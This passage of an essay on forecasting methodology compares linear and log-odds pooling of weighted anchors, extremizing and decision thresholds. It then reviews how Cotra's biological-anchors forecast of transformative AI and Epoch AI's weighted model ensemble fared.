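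Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists the traits of its most accurate members, known as superforecasters. One trait is being "dragonfly-eyed", which means valuing diverse views and combining them into one's own. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, so they weren't just lucky.

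In a companion post, AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score.

These results don't show how much of the advantage came from using many views. Being dragonfly-eyed is one of more than a dozen traits on the list, along with intelligence, numeracy and a willingness to change one's mind. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) attributes the project's win over the simple average of the crowd to training, teamwork, selecting the best people and a carefully tuned method of combining forecasts. *Better forecasting*, a set of teaching notes, says the project gave extra weight to its top forecasters and then "extremised" the result, moving the combined probability further from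 50%. If anything, the project is evidence for unequal weights.

But those weights applied to people whose earlier forecasts the organizers had already scored. The questions were mostly about geopolitics and had answers within a few years at most. A superforecaster who considers several views can also rely on one for an election and another for a war. None of this tests whether giving analogies fixed numerical weights can improve a forecast about distant AI systems.

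### Would equal weights suit anchors for ML?

Almost all of these studies combine forecasts of a quantity that is observed repeatedly, such as the monthly number of airline passengers. A forecaster who wants to know whether a new kind of AI will deceive its developers may get only one answer, years later. The puzzle also isn't direct evidence against Steinhardt's weights, because he chose them by judgment instead of estimating them from a small sample. Weights chosen this way have no sampling error, but they can still favor the wrong anchor.

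The 64% threshold is a useful check on these weights. Steinhardt considers both 2:1 and 1:2 defensible for current ML and thought experiments. Someone who thought the two ratios about equally likely to be right would do better to weight these anchors equally. Steinhardt may be more confident in one ratio, since a person can find a view defensible and still think it's probably wrong. For another pair, current ML and non-human animals, most people would easily pass the threshold.

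That is why equal weights would be a poor default for his whole list. They would give two-thirds of the total weight to the six anchors he considers minor, which now have 16% between them. The result would also depend on how he happened to draw up the list. With only the three main anchors, each would get a third, instead of 44%, 33% and 22%. Clemen cites a study in which most of the improvement came from combining the first two or three forecasts, so a short list may not lose much accuracy.

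*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) uses three anchors to estimate how good AI could ever become at forecasting, on a rough scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfection is 100. Prediction markets' improvement over simple statistical models suggests a limit of 56, one elite team's lead over other professionals suggests 65, and computers' lead over people at chess suggests 85. The post presents these results as a range, without weighting them. Their plain average is 69, and doubling the weight of any one anchor gives between 66 and 73. For most purposes, the range of 56 to 85 is more useful than any of these averages.

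Equal weights are harder to justify when some anchors don't give a number. In the earlier coding benchmark example, the trend gives 70% and the other two anchors are uninformative. Counting each of those two as 50% and averaging all three equally gives 57%, which discards much of what the forecaster knows. It would be better to leave those two out of that forecast.

For anchors that give numbers, a reasonable default is to remove the clearly bad ones, group those that rely on the same evidence, and weight the groups equally. Forecasters can then move to about 2:1 where they have a good reason to trust one group more. A method Clemen describes may help them decide. For each pair of forecasts, they estimate the probability that one will do better than the other and use it as that forecast's weight. The method has worked well where data are scarce, and it doesn't require believing that either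 anchor is the true model. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, the better estimate would come closer to the truth about 70% of the time. A weight of 0.7 on it gives a variance of 0.85, only slightly above the best possible 0.80.

More extreme weights need a track record, and how long it must be depends on the forecaster's goal. Qian and colleagues distinguish between finding the best single forecast and finding the best mixture. The mixture could be more accurate, but it is harder to learn. With nine forecasts and a hundred outcomes, their formulas imply that learning the best mixture adds about ten times as much error as learning the best single forecast, ignoring constants the formulas omit. They recommend including the plain average as one of the candidates. Someone forecasting ML could do this by recording the plain average next to each anchor's own probability, and keeping it as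 the default until another candidate has clearly beaten it on resolved questions.

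## How much does the forecast change when the weights change?

Before arguing about weights, a forecaster can check whether they make any difference. If every anchor gives 20%, the average is 20% whatever the weights, so weights matter only as far as the anchors disagree. Under linear pooling, with probabilities $p_i$, weights $w_i$ and $W$ for the sum of the weights, the forecast is

$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{W}$$

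and its sensitivity to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial w_i} = \frac{p_i - P}{W}$$

Raising an anchor's weight moves the forecast toward that anchor's probability. The forecast moves further if that probability is far from the current forecast, and less if the other weights are already large. Suppose Steinhardt's weights, which add up to 10.7, give a forecast of 20%, while thought experiments alone give 50%. Doubling the weight of thought experiments from 2 to 4 then raises the forecast by nearly five percentage points. If non-human animals, with a weight of 0.1, gave 100% and all the other anchors gave 20%, the forecast would still be below 21%.

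### An example with a large disagreement

In an invented example, a forecaster wants the probability that a new kind of failure will force a company to shut down an AI service by 2030. Current ML gives 2%, because nothing like it has happened yet, and thought experiments give 50%. The table shows the forecast for five ratios of the weight on current ML to the weight on thought experiments, using linear pooling and then log-odds pooling. The last column shows linear pooling for a different question, on which the two anchors give 20% and 30%.

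| Current ML : thought experiments | Linear (2% and 50%) | Log-odds (2% and 50%) | Linear (20% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 10% | 3.8% | 21.7% |
| 2:1 | 18% | 6.9% | 23.3% |
| 1:1 | 26% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1:2 | 34% | 21.5% | 26.7% |
| 1:5 | 42% | 34.3% | 28.3% |

Changing the weights from 5:1 to 1:5 moves the linear pool by 32 points on the first question and by less than 7 on the second. Few decisions would depend on a difference that small, so even people who disagree sharply about the weights would rarely need to resolve their disagreement for the second question.

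At 2:1, lowering the 50% anchor to 30% has about the same effect on the linear pool as changing the ratio to 4:1. Switching from linear to log-odds pooling nearly cancels out a reversal of the weights, since linear pooling at 2:1 gives 18% and log-odds pooling at 1:2 gives 21.5%.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds:

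$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

In the example, the odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1. With equal weights, their geometric mean is 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%. Statisticians have proposed many other rules, but these two are the most studied. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the early proposals.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, compare pooling with reporting the number from one anchor picked at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. They prove that linear pooling gives the largest guaranteed improvement over the random pick under the Brier score, and log-odds pooling gives the largest under the logarithmic score. With equal weights on 2% and 50%, log-odds pooling gives a forecast of 12.5%, which improves on the random pick's average logarithmic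 score by 0.22 whether or not the failure happens. Linear pooling gives 26%, which improves it by 0.96 if the failure happens but by only 0.06 if it doesn't.

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most in how they treat small probabilities. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the logarithmic score but nearly the same under the Brier score. This suggests log-odds pooling for someone who cares about that difference. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that decisions depend on probabilities, because expected loss is probability times loss. If one expert says 1% or 3% and another says 0.01% or less, most of the expected loss comes from the first expert's number, but with log-odds pooling the second expert's number lowers the combined estimate.

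The rules also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose the forecaster sees evidence that would be four times as likely if the failure were coming as if it were not. With log-odds pooling and equal weights, the forecast becomes 36% whether the forecaster updates the two anchors before pooling them or pools first and then updates. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Linear pooling lacks it, since pooling first gives 58% and updating first gives 44%. The two results agree if the forecaster also updates the weights. The evidence was more likely under the thought-experiment anchor than under the current-ML anchor, so by Bayes' rule the weight on thought experiments rises from 50% to 70%, and both orders then give 58%. Linear pooling is therefore consistent for someone who treats a weight as the probability that an anchor is right.

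Log-odds pooling has a different flaw. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case with three experts and three outcomes, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Linear pooling gives each outcome a third, but log-odds pooling gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A forecaster could rescale the log-odds results to add up to 100%, but then the probability of A would depend on whether anyone had asked about B and C.

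The two pooling methods differ most when anchors predict a date. Suppose one anchor puts an event around 2030 and another puts it around 2040, each as a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. As Steinhardt and Jagadeesan explain, drawing a date from the linear pool means picking one of the curves at random and then drawing from it. The pool has two humps and gives 2035 a probability of about 1%. Log-odds pooling, extended to dates in the usual way, gives a single hump centered on 2035 and a probability of about 20% for that year. If the anchors are rival accounts of how AI will develop, this is a bad answer, because it confidently forecasts a date that is very unlikely under both.

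Log-odds pooling makes more sense than linear pooling if the experts have seen different amounts of the same evidence. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who all follow one stream of evidence but stop at random times. The experts who follow it longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme probabilities. Log-odds pooling gives extreme probabilities more influence, so it beat linear pooling across a wide range of settings.

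Log-odds pooling also did better than linear pooling on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.130 compared with 0.138 (lower is better). Giving recent predictions more weight improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, so the weights mattered about twice as much as the pooling rule. These results are weaker evidence about anchors, because the people making the predictions could draw on everything they knew, whereas an estimate from a single anchor leaves out most of what the forecaster knows.

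### Probabilities near zero

If thought experiments still give 50% but current ML gives one in a million instead of 2%, the linear pool with equal weights barely changes, from 26% to 25%, while the log-odds pool falls from 12.5% to 0.1%. If any anchor gives exactly zero, the log-odds pool is also zero, however small the weight on that anchor. Under linear pooling, a single anchor can keep the forecast high whatever the others imply.

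Which of these is better depends on where the extreme number came from. Another commenter described ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket with random numbers will win. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. Linear pooling gives about 1%, which is far too high. A third commenter replied with a case where linear pooling is closer to the truth. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine consider only the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can get both right.

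When forecasters use current ML as an anchor for an event that has never happened, the anchor's probability depends on how many past systems they count. By the 1/(*n* + 2) rule of thumb, a failure that none of 20 earlier systems has had gets a probability of 4.5%, and one that none of 200 has had gets 0.5%. If a rival anchor gives 50% and the two get equal weight, the forecast is 27% or 25% under linear pooling, but 18% or 7% under log-odds pooling. Forecasters who use log-odds pooling therefore have to be much more careful about which past systems they count.

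Linear pooling is the better default for anchors that contradict each other, such as a perfect optimizer and a simple extension of today's systems. Log-odds pooling suits anchors that could both be right, such as humans and organizations, as long as no outcome has been given a probability of zero without good reason.

### When the answer lies outside the range

Both rules always give a forecast between the lowest and highest probabilities, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. Suppose two forecasters have no idea how often AI agents misreport their results, so both start at 50%. Each watches two tests, different from the other's, and sees misreporting both times. By a standard calculation, each now gives a 75% chance of misreporting in the next test, while someone who had seen all four tests would give 83%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne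 and colleagues, 2017) uses this calculation as one of its examples. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 75% because both include the starting 50%, which should be counted once. The correct formula here gives each forecaster a weight of 2/3 and the starting 50% a weight of −1/3.

Moving an average further from its starting point in this way is a form of extremizing, which the Good Judgment Project used on its combined forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, explain that an average doesn't behave like a forecast that combines the forecasters' information. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds a cause unrelated to information. Probabilities can't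 go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end tend to push an average toward 50%. Averaging log-odds, which have no such limits, arguably avoids this second problem but not the first.

People often describe extremizing as pushing a forecast away from 50%, but that is correct only if 50% was the starting point. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. The general formula, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the generalized logarithmic pool, includes the starting probability $p_0$. Writing $L(p)$ for the log-odds of $p$,

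$$L(P) = L(p_0) + \sum_i w_i\,\big(L(p_i) - L(p_0)\big)$$

The weights no longer have to add up to 1. If the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, each forecaster should get a weight of 1. For example, suppose two forecasters with independent evidence each give a forecast of 25%. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined forecast is 10%. If both started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined forecast is 50%. Any ordinary average gives 25% in both cases.

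How far to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If the two forecasters above had watched the same two tests, 75% would be right and extremizing would be a mistake. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when forecasters share evidence, it can even be right to move the average back toward the starting point. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) considers an aggregator who knows the starting point but not how the experts' evidence overlaps. The paper's method multiplies the average's distance from the starting point by a factor that approaches the square root of 3, about 1.7, as the number of experts grows. With three experts, extremizing guarantees 60% of the possible improvement over the starting point, compared with 52% for averaging and 33% for picking one expert at random.

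This guarantee requires that each further piece of evidence adds less than the last. Without that condition, no method works in every case. Suppose two experts each see a different coin toss and must forecast whether the tosses match. They could work out the answer by sharing what they saw, but each alone can only say 50%.

Extremizing has a good record, with some notable failures. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events, and the formula beat several common methods. On the Metaculus questions, multiplying the average log-odds by 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse, while multiplying by 1.5 improved it slightly. Metaculus forecasters had become much less underconfident over the years, so a factor fitted to their old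 predictions could easily be too large for new ones.

Extremizing can produce a forecast higher than any of the anchors. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5%, and current ML and studies of organizations would each raise that to 20% on separate evidence. Any weighted average of the two anchors is 20%, but the formula gives 54%. Agreement between anchors can therefore be much more informative than an average suggests. But one person reasoning from all the anchors usually has the same few facts in mind, so a forecaster who can't say what separate evidence each anchor contributes should not extremize.

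### The ratio at which a decision changes

A forecast often matters only because it leads someone to do something or not. Suppose a company can spend \$5 million on a precaution that would certainly prevent the new failure, which would otherwise cost \$20 million. The precaution is worth buying if the failure's probability is above 5/20, or 25%. With anchors at $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a threshold $t$ between them, the linear pool equals the threshold when

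$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{p_2 - t}{t - p_1} = \frac{50 - 25}{25 - 2} \approx 1.1$$

The company should buy the precaution unless current ML gets more than about 1.1 times as much weight as thought experiments. It doesn't need to work out the exact ratio, only whether it is above 1.1.

Steinhardt accepts two ratios in *Anchor Weights for ML*, 2:1 and 1:2, and they lead to opposite decisions. At 2:1 the forecast is 18% and the company does nothing, while at 1:2 it is 34% and the company acts. The 5:1 ratio he rejects leads to the same decision as 2:1.

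With log-odds pooling, however, the forecast reaches 25% only when thought experiments have about 2.5 times the weight of current ML, so the company would do nothing at either 2:1 or 1:2. If the precaution cost \$2 million, the threshold would be 10%. Linear pooling would then favor acting at both ratios, while log-odds pooling would favor acting only at 1:2. The company therefore can't tell whether the disputed weights affect its decision until it has chosen a pooling rule.

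With the \$5 million precaution and linear pooling, choosing the wrong weights costs the company less than \$2 million on average. If it acts on 34% when 18% was the better forecast, it spends \$5 million to avoid an expected loss of \$3.6 million, wasting \$1.4 million. If it does nothing because it believes 18% when 34% was better, it accepts an expected loss of \$6.8 million to save \$5 million, and is \$1.8 million worse off. It would therefore make no sense to spend \$3 million on research into whether 2:1 or 1:2 is right.

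### A range of weights

Forecasters who can't choose between 2:1 and 1:2 could report that the probability is between 18% and 34%. With more anchors, they can set a range for each weight and calculate the forecast for every combination in which each weight is at the top or bottom of its range. Under linear pooling, the highest and lowest possible forecasts always come from such combinations. For example, suppose current ML gives 2%, complex systems give 20% and thought experiments give 50%. Steinhardt's 4:3:2 gives a forecast of 19%. If each weight could be anything from half to double his number, there are eight combinations to check, and the forecast could be from 9% to 31%.

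Philosophers call this kind of belief an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have a precise probability and together represent one person's beliefs. Its example is someone who gives a 75% chance of more than four degrees of global warming by 2080, though nothing in the evidence seems to favor that number over 75.001%. The philosopher Mark Kaplan thinks that a person who insists on an exact number in such cases isn't respecting the evidence.

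Supporters of ranges also point to a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. People seem to avoid bets whose chances they don't know. A range can show that the chances are unknown, but a single number can't. Similarly, someone might trust a 26% forecast based on hundreds of past cases more than one reached by averaging 2% and 50%.

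The main objection to using a range of probabilities is that a person still has to decide what to do. Adam Elga illustrates this with two bets in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010). If it rains tomorrow, bet A loses \$10 and bet B wins \$15. If it stays dry, A wins \$15 and B loses \$10. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain \$5. Someone with a precise probability of rain will take A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they will always take at least one. But if someone's probability ranges from 10% to 80%, both bets seem optional, so they could turn down each in turn and miss a certain profit. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person would have precise probabilities.

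One response is to judge every bet by the middle of the range, here 45%. Elga replies that evidence too vague to support an exact probability can't support an exact betting price either. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person could turn down both bets, since nothing obliges them to use the same probability twice. Other critics argue that Elga's standards of rationality are too strict, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make sensible sequences of choices. Elga's argument is about perfectly rational agents, so it doesn't show that a forecaster with rough weights should hide how rough those weights are.

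The company still has to decide whether to buy the precaution, and the range of 18% to 34% includes its 25% threshold. If it uses the middle of the range, it acts on 26%, as if it had given the two anchors equal weights. If it prepares for the worst case, it acts on 34%, as if it had chosen weights of 1:2. Each way of turning the range into a decision amounts to choosing a weight. If the threshold were 10% or 40%, the whole range would be on one side of it, and the company could decide without settling the weights.

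## What happened when weighted anchors were used to date transformative AI?

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used weighted anchors to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Her answer could affect a lot of spending, because the foundation had about \$20 billion, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the forecast on Astral Codex Ten. Her median was about 2050. By 2026 that looked roughly twenty years too late, but the weights contributed little to the error.

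Cotra's anchors all estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. A transformative model is one whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. Because the estimates are rival answers to one question, the weight on each can reasonably stand for the probability that it is right. Weights on Steinhardt's anchors, which suggest how future systems might behave, are hard to interpret this way.

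### Six estimates of one number

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a general intelligence is possible, then asked how much computation went into "training" it. The answer depends on what one counts as training. A 2022 guide by the research organization Epoch AI sets out her six versions, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Median FLOP | Weight |
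|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
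| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm.

The three horizon anchors take more steps to calculate. Cotra estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and assumed that a transformative model would need about as many per "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. She then worked out how many parameters such a model would have if it resembled existing networks, and how many examples it would need to learn from. Finally, she multiplied the operations per subjective second by the number of examples and the length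 of each one. She called this length the effective horizon, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Feedback on writing the next word comes almost at once, while feedback on running a company might take years. Cotra considered the horizon her largest uncertainty, which is presumably why she used three anchors for it.

She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because its estimate seemed far too low. Engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and the estimate implied a substantial chance that a model as large as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, would already be transformative. She gave the genome anchor less weight because successful networks don't look much like genomes. The horizon anchors, which most resemble the way engineers train models, got a combined 65%.

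The last row improves on Steinhardt's list, which has no entry for the possibility that every anchor is wrong. But Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that the anchors are all too low and nothing for them all being too high.

The medium-horizon anchor has 30% of the weight on smaller estimates and 40% on larger ones. If we treat each anchor as a single number, moving the median to a smaller estimate would require shifting 20 points of weight from the larger estimates to the smaller ones. So people could disagree substantially about the weights and still get nearly the same median.

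### From computation to a date

Cotra then forecast when someone could afford that much computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these rates make effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

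A rough calculation shows how this leads to 2050. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon estimate was about 300 billion times larger. Growth of 2.5 times a year would close that gap in 29 years, by 2049. Cotra's full model had faster growth before 2025 and limits on how far each trend could go. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050.

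### A wrong method or a loose upper bound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, rejected the approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that you can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that mistake because we know how brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing computation seems more sensible only because we know much less about how brains use it or how the first human-level AI would.

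If that is right, no set of weights can fix the forecast. "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you", he writes. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but he expected the biological estimates to be wrong in the same direction. Researchers look for methods that take fewer resources, so over thirty years they would probably find one that needed much less computation.

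Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress to the past. By his reckoning, it implied that someone using 2006 methods could have matched any deep-learning achievement of 2021 with only about fifty times as much computation, which he found absurd. He also suspected that such a loosely determined rate had helped produce a forecast of thirty years. According to a half-serious law credited to the writer Charles Platt, AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away.

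In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, called the report the forecast he found most informative. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that people pointed out, but argued in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that they didn't make the method useless. On his interpretation, Cotra described one expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time anyone can afford it, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper way, so the date is a soft upper limit. New methods would make transformative AI arrive earlier without refuting the argument.

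Yudkowsky answered that even an upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy route would work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level of a GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond that, but developers changed the training methods as well as the scale, so this progress doesn't show what scale alone would have done.

If the anchors are upper limits, as Karnofsky's defense implies, they should be averaged only when it is unclear which of them hold. Each weight should then be the probability that the route in question works. If three people reliably say that a train will leave no later than five, six and eight o'clock, the useful figure is five. Cotra, however, treated 2050 as a rough central estimate rather than purely an upper limit, because she thought unforeseen obstacles could delay transformative AI and routes needing less computation could bring it sooner.

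Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the fit with Platt's law. His own median was forty years away, and he knew people who had used the same report to reach fifteen years or less. This range shows that the method doesn't automatically produce a forecast of thirty years, but also how much freedom it leaves its users.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, that Cotra's 169-page report depended on a few uncertain inputs. If hardware prices stopped improving, her model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 instead of 78%. Defenders replied that this changed the input about ten-million-fold, and that it made much less difference to forecasts for the next decade or two. That reply works for hardware prices, but it turned out to matter more that Cotra, as nostalgebraist noted almost as an aside, admitted to having done very little research on algorithmic progress.

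### Epoch AI's weights on five models

In January 2023, Epoch AI reviewed published forecasts of transformative or human-level AI and included biological anchors in a larger ensemble. Eight staff members judged how likely each of five models was to have roughly the right assumptions and method. Epoch AI rescaled each person's answers to add up to 1, then averaged them across the eight people.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
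|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |
| Published average | 8% | 27% | 54% | |

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors take the outside view about as far as it will go. They ignore what AI systems can do and count the time that researchers have spent failing to build transformative AI. The starting point is the 1/(*n* + 2) rule of thumb from earlier. With no failures yet, it gives 1/2, which is far too high for the first year of a new science. Davidson therefore considers a family of rules with other starting chances. In a simple version, with a starting chance of $p$, the chance after $n$ failures is

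$$\frac{1}{n + 1/p}$$

Suppose each calendar year since 1956, when AI became a recognized field, counts as one attempt. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of success by 2050 is then 32% if $p$, the chance of success on the first attempt, is 1/2, 16% if it is 1/100 and 8% if it is 1/300. A forecaster can also count researcher-years or increases in computation as attempts. Both have grown quickly, so counting them puts more attempts in the coming decades and raises the chance. So even with a model that uses almost no information about AI, the forecaster has to choose a starting date, a starting chance and a unit.

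The phase-transitions model uses the economist Robin Hanson's work on how many times the world economy doubled between past jumps to faster growth. The insights model combines a count of major AI discoveries since 1945 with a guess at what fraction of the necessary discoveries they represent. The last model estimates when hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will all be good enough to run a copy of a human brain on a computer. Epoch AI's staff gave it little weight because current AI progress has little to do with brain emulation.

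The average in the last row puts the median at 2089. Multiplying the figures in the table gives slightly different averages, such as 29% instead of 27% for 2050 and 6% instead of 8% for 2030. The differences come partly from rounding and partly because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each model's few known points and averaged the curves. The staff's listed weights for biological anchors also average 0.52, not 0.50.

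The staff's individual weights varied a great deal. Applied to the 2050 column, the eight sets give 16%, 25%, 26%, 28%, 28%, 35%, 38% and 41%. Nearly all of this variation comes from the weight on Cotra's biological anchors, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Three of the other four models give between 8% and 11%, and nobody gave the fourth, brain emulation, a weight above 0.07, so the forecast is close to 10% plus 37 points times the weight on biological anchors.

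In the rounded figures for 2050, the choice of weights matters more than the pooling method, although Epoch AI concluded that the result was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. With the average weights, log-odds pooling gives 24% and linear pooling gives 29%, a difference of five points, while the forecast varies by 25 points depending on which staff member's weights are used. For 2100, both pooling methods give 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion is more plausible for dates centuries away, by which time one model may give a probability of almost 100% that transformative AI has arrived. That would pull a log-odds pool close to 100%, but a linear pool would stay lower until the other models also gave high probabilities.

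Epoch AI separately combined five judgment-based forecasts: a survey of 738 machine learning researchers, the Metaculus community, the forecasting team Samotsvety, and the personal forecasts of Cotra and Karnofsky. Samotsvety got the largest weight, 0.40. Epoch AI used log-odds pooling for these forecasts, because each already took many considerations into account, and got a median of 2045. That is 44 years earlier than the average of the models, because the people expected transformative AI much sooner than most of the models implied. The pooling rule doesn't explain the gap, since linear pooling of the same judgments gives the same 57% probability of transformative AI by 2050.

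Epoch AI justified linear pooling of the models by treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions are true. This requires exactly one of the five models to be right, and rescaling the staff's answers to sum to 100% hides any doubt about that. A staff member who gave each model a 5% chance of being right would end up with the same weights as one who gave each 20%, even though the first thinks there is a 75% chance that all five are wrong.

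### The error that all the anchors shared

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to find out which part of the model had failed. He writes that most estimates for human-level AI by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

The choice of anchors made little difference to the forecast. The highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a medium horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. This is what one would expect from that anchor's position in Cotra's list. Alexander leaves open whether the averaging worked as intended or was lucky.

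The main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She thought progress on a transformative task would probably be slower, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. Later research found that the rate of progress varies tenfold between tasks and is much faster at the frontier, where plenty of improvements remain. Alexander puts actual algorithmic progress at about 200% a year, compared with about 30% in the forecast.

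Alexander took the actual figures from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which relied on Epoch AI's measurements. Effective computation had grown about 10.7-fold a year, because developers used 3.6 times as much computation each year and used it 3 times as efficiently. Alexander says Cotra had expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year. This may be a slip, since 3.6 is also the measured growth in raw computation. With 3.6-fold growth, the medium-horizon anchor would have given 2041, not 2049. Crox puts the growth in a later version of the model at 2.5-fold a year.

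The next table extends the earlier rough calculation to all six anchors. It starts from GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that growth never slows.

| Anchor | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

All the anchors use the same growth rate, so changing it moves every date. At the slower rate, no choice of weights gives a date before 2033, even if all the weight goes on an anchor that Cotra considered almost ruled out. The weights matter less at the faster rate, where moving from the short horizon to the long one adds five years, compared with twelve at the slower rate.

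The same arithmetic shows how much each part of the error shifted the date. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time without lengthening it, the medium-horizon anchor would have given 2043. The measured rate of algorithmic progress would have given 2035, and adding the measured growth in raw computation would have given 2031. More than three-quarters of the difference therefore comes from algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least. This includes the roughly one-third that comes from her decision to adjust the evidence toward slower progress.

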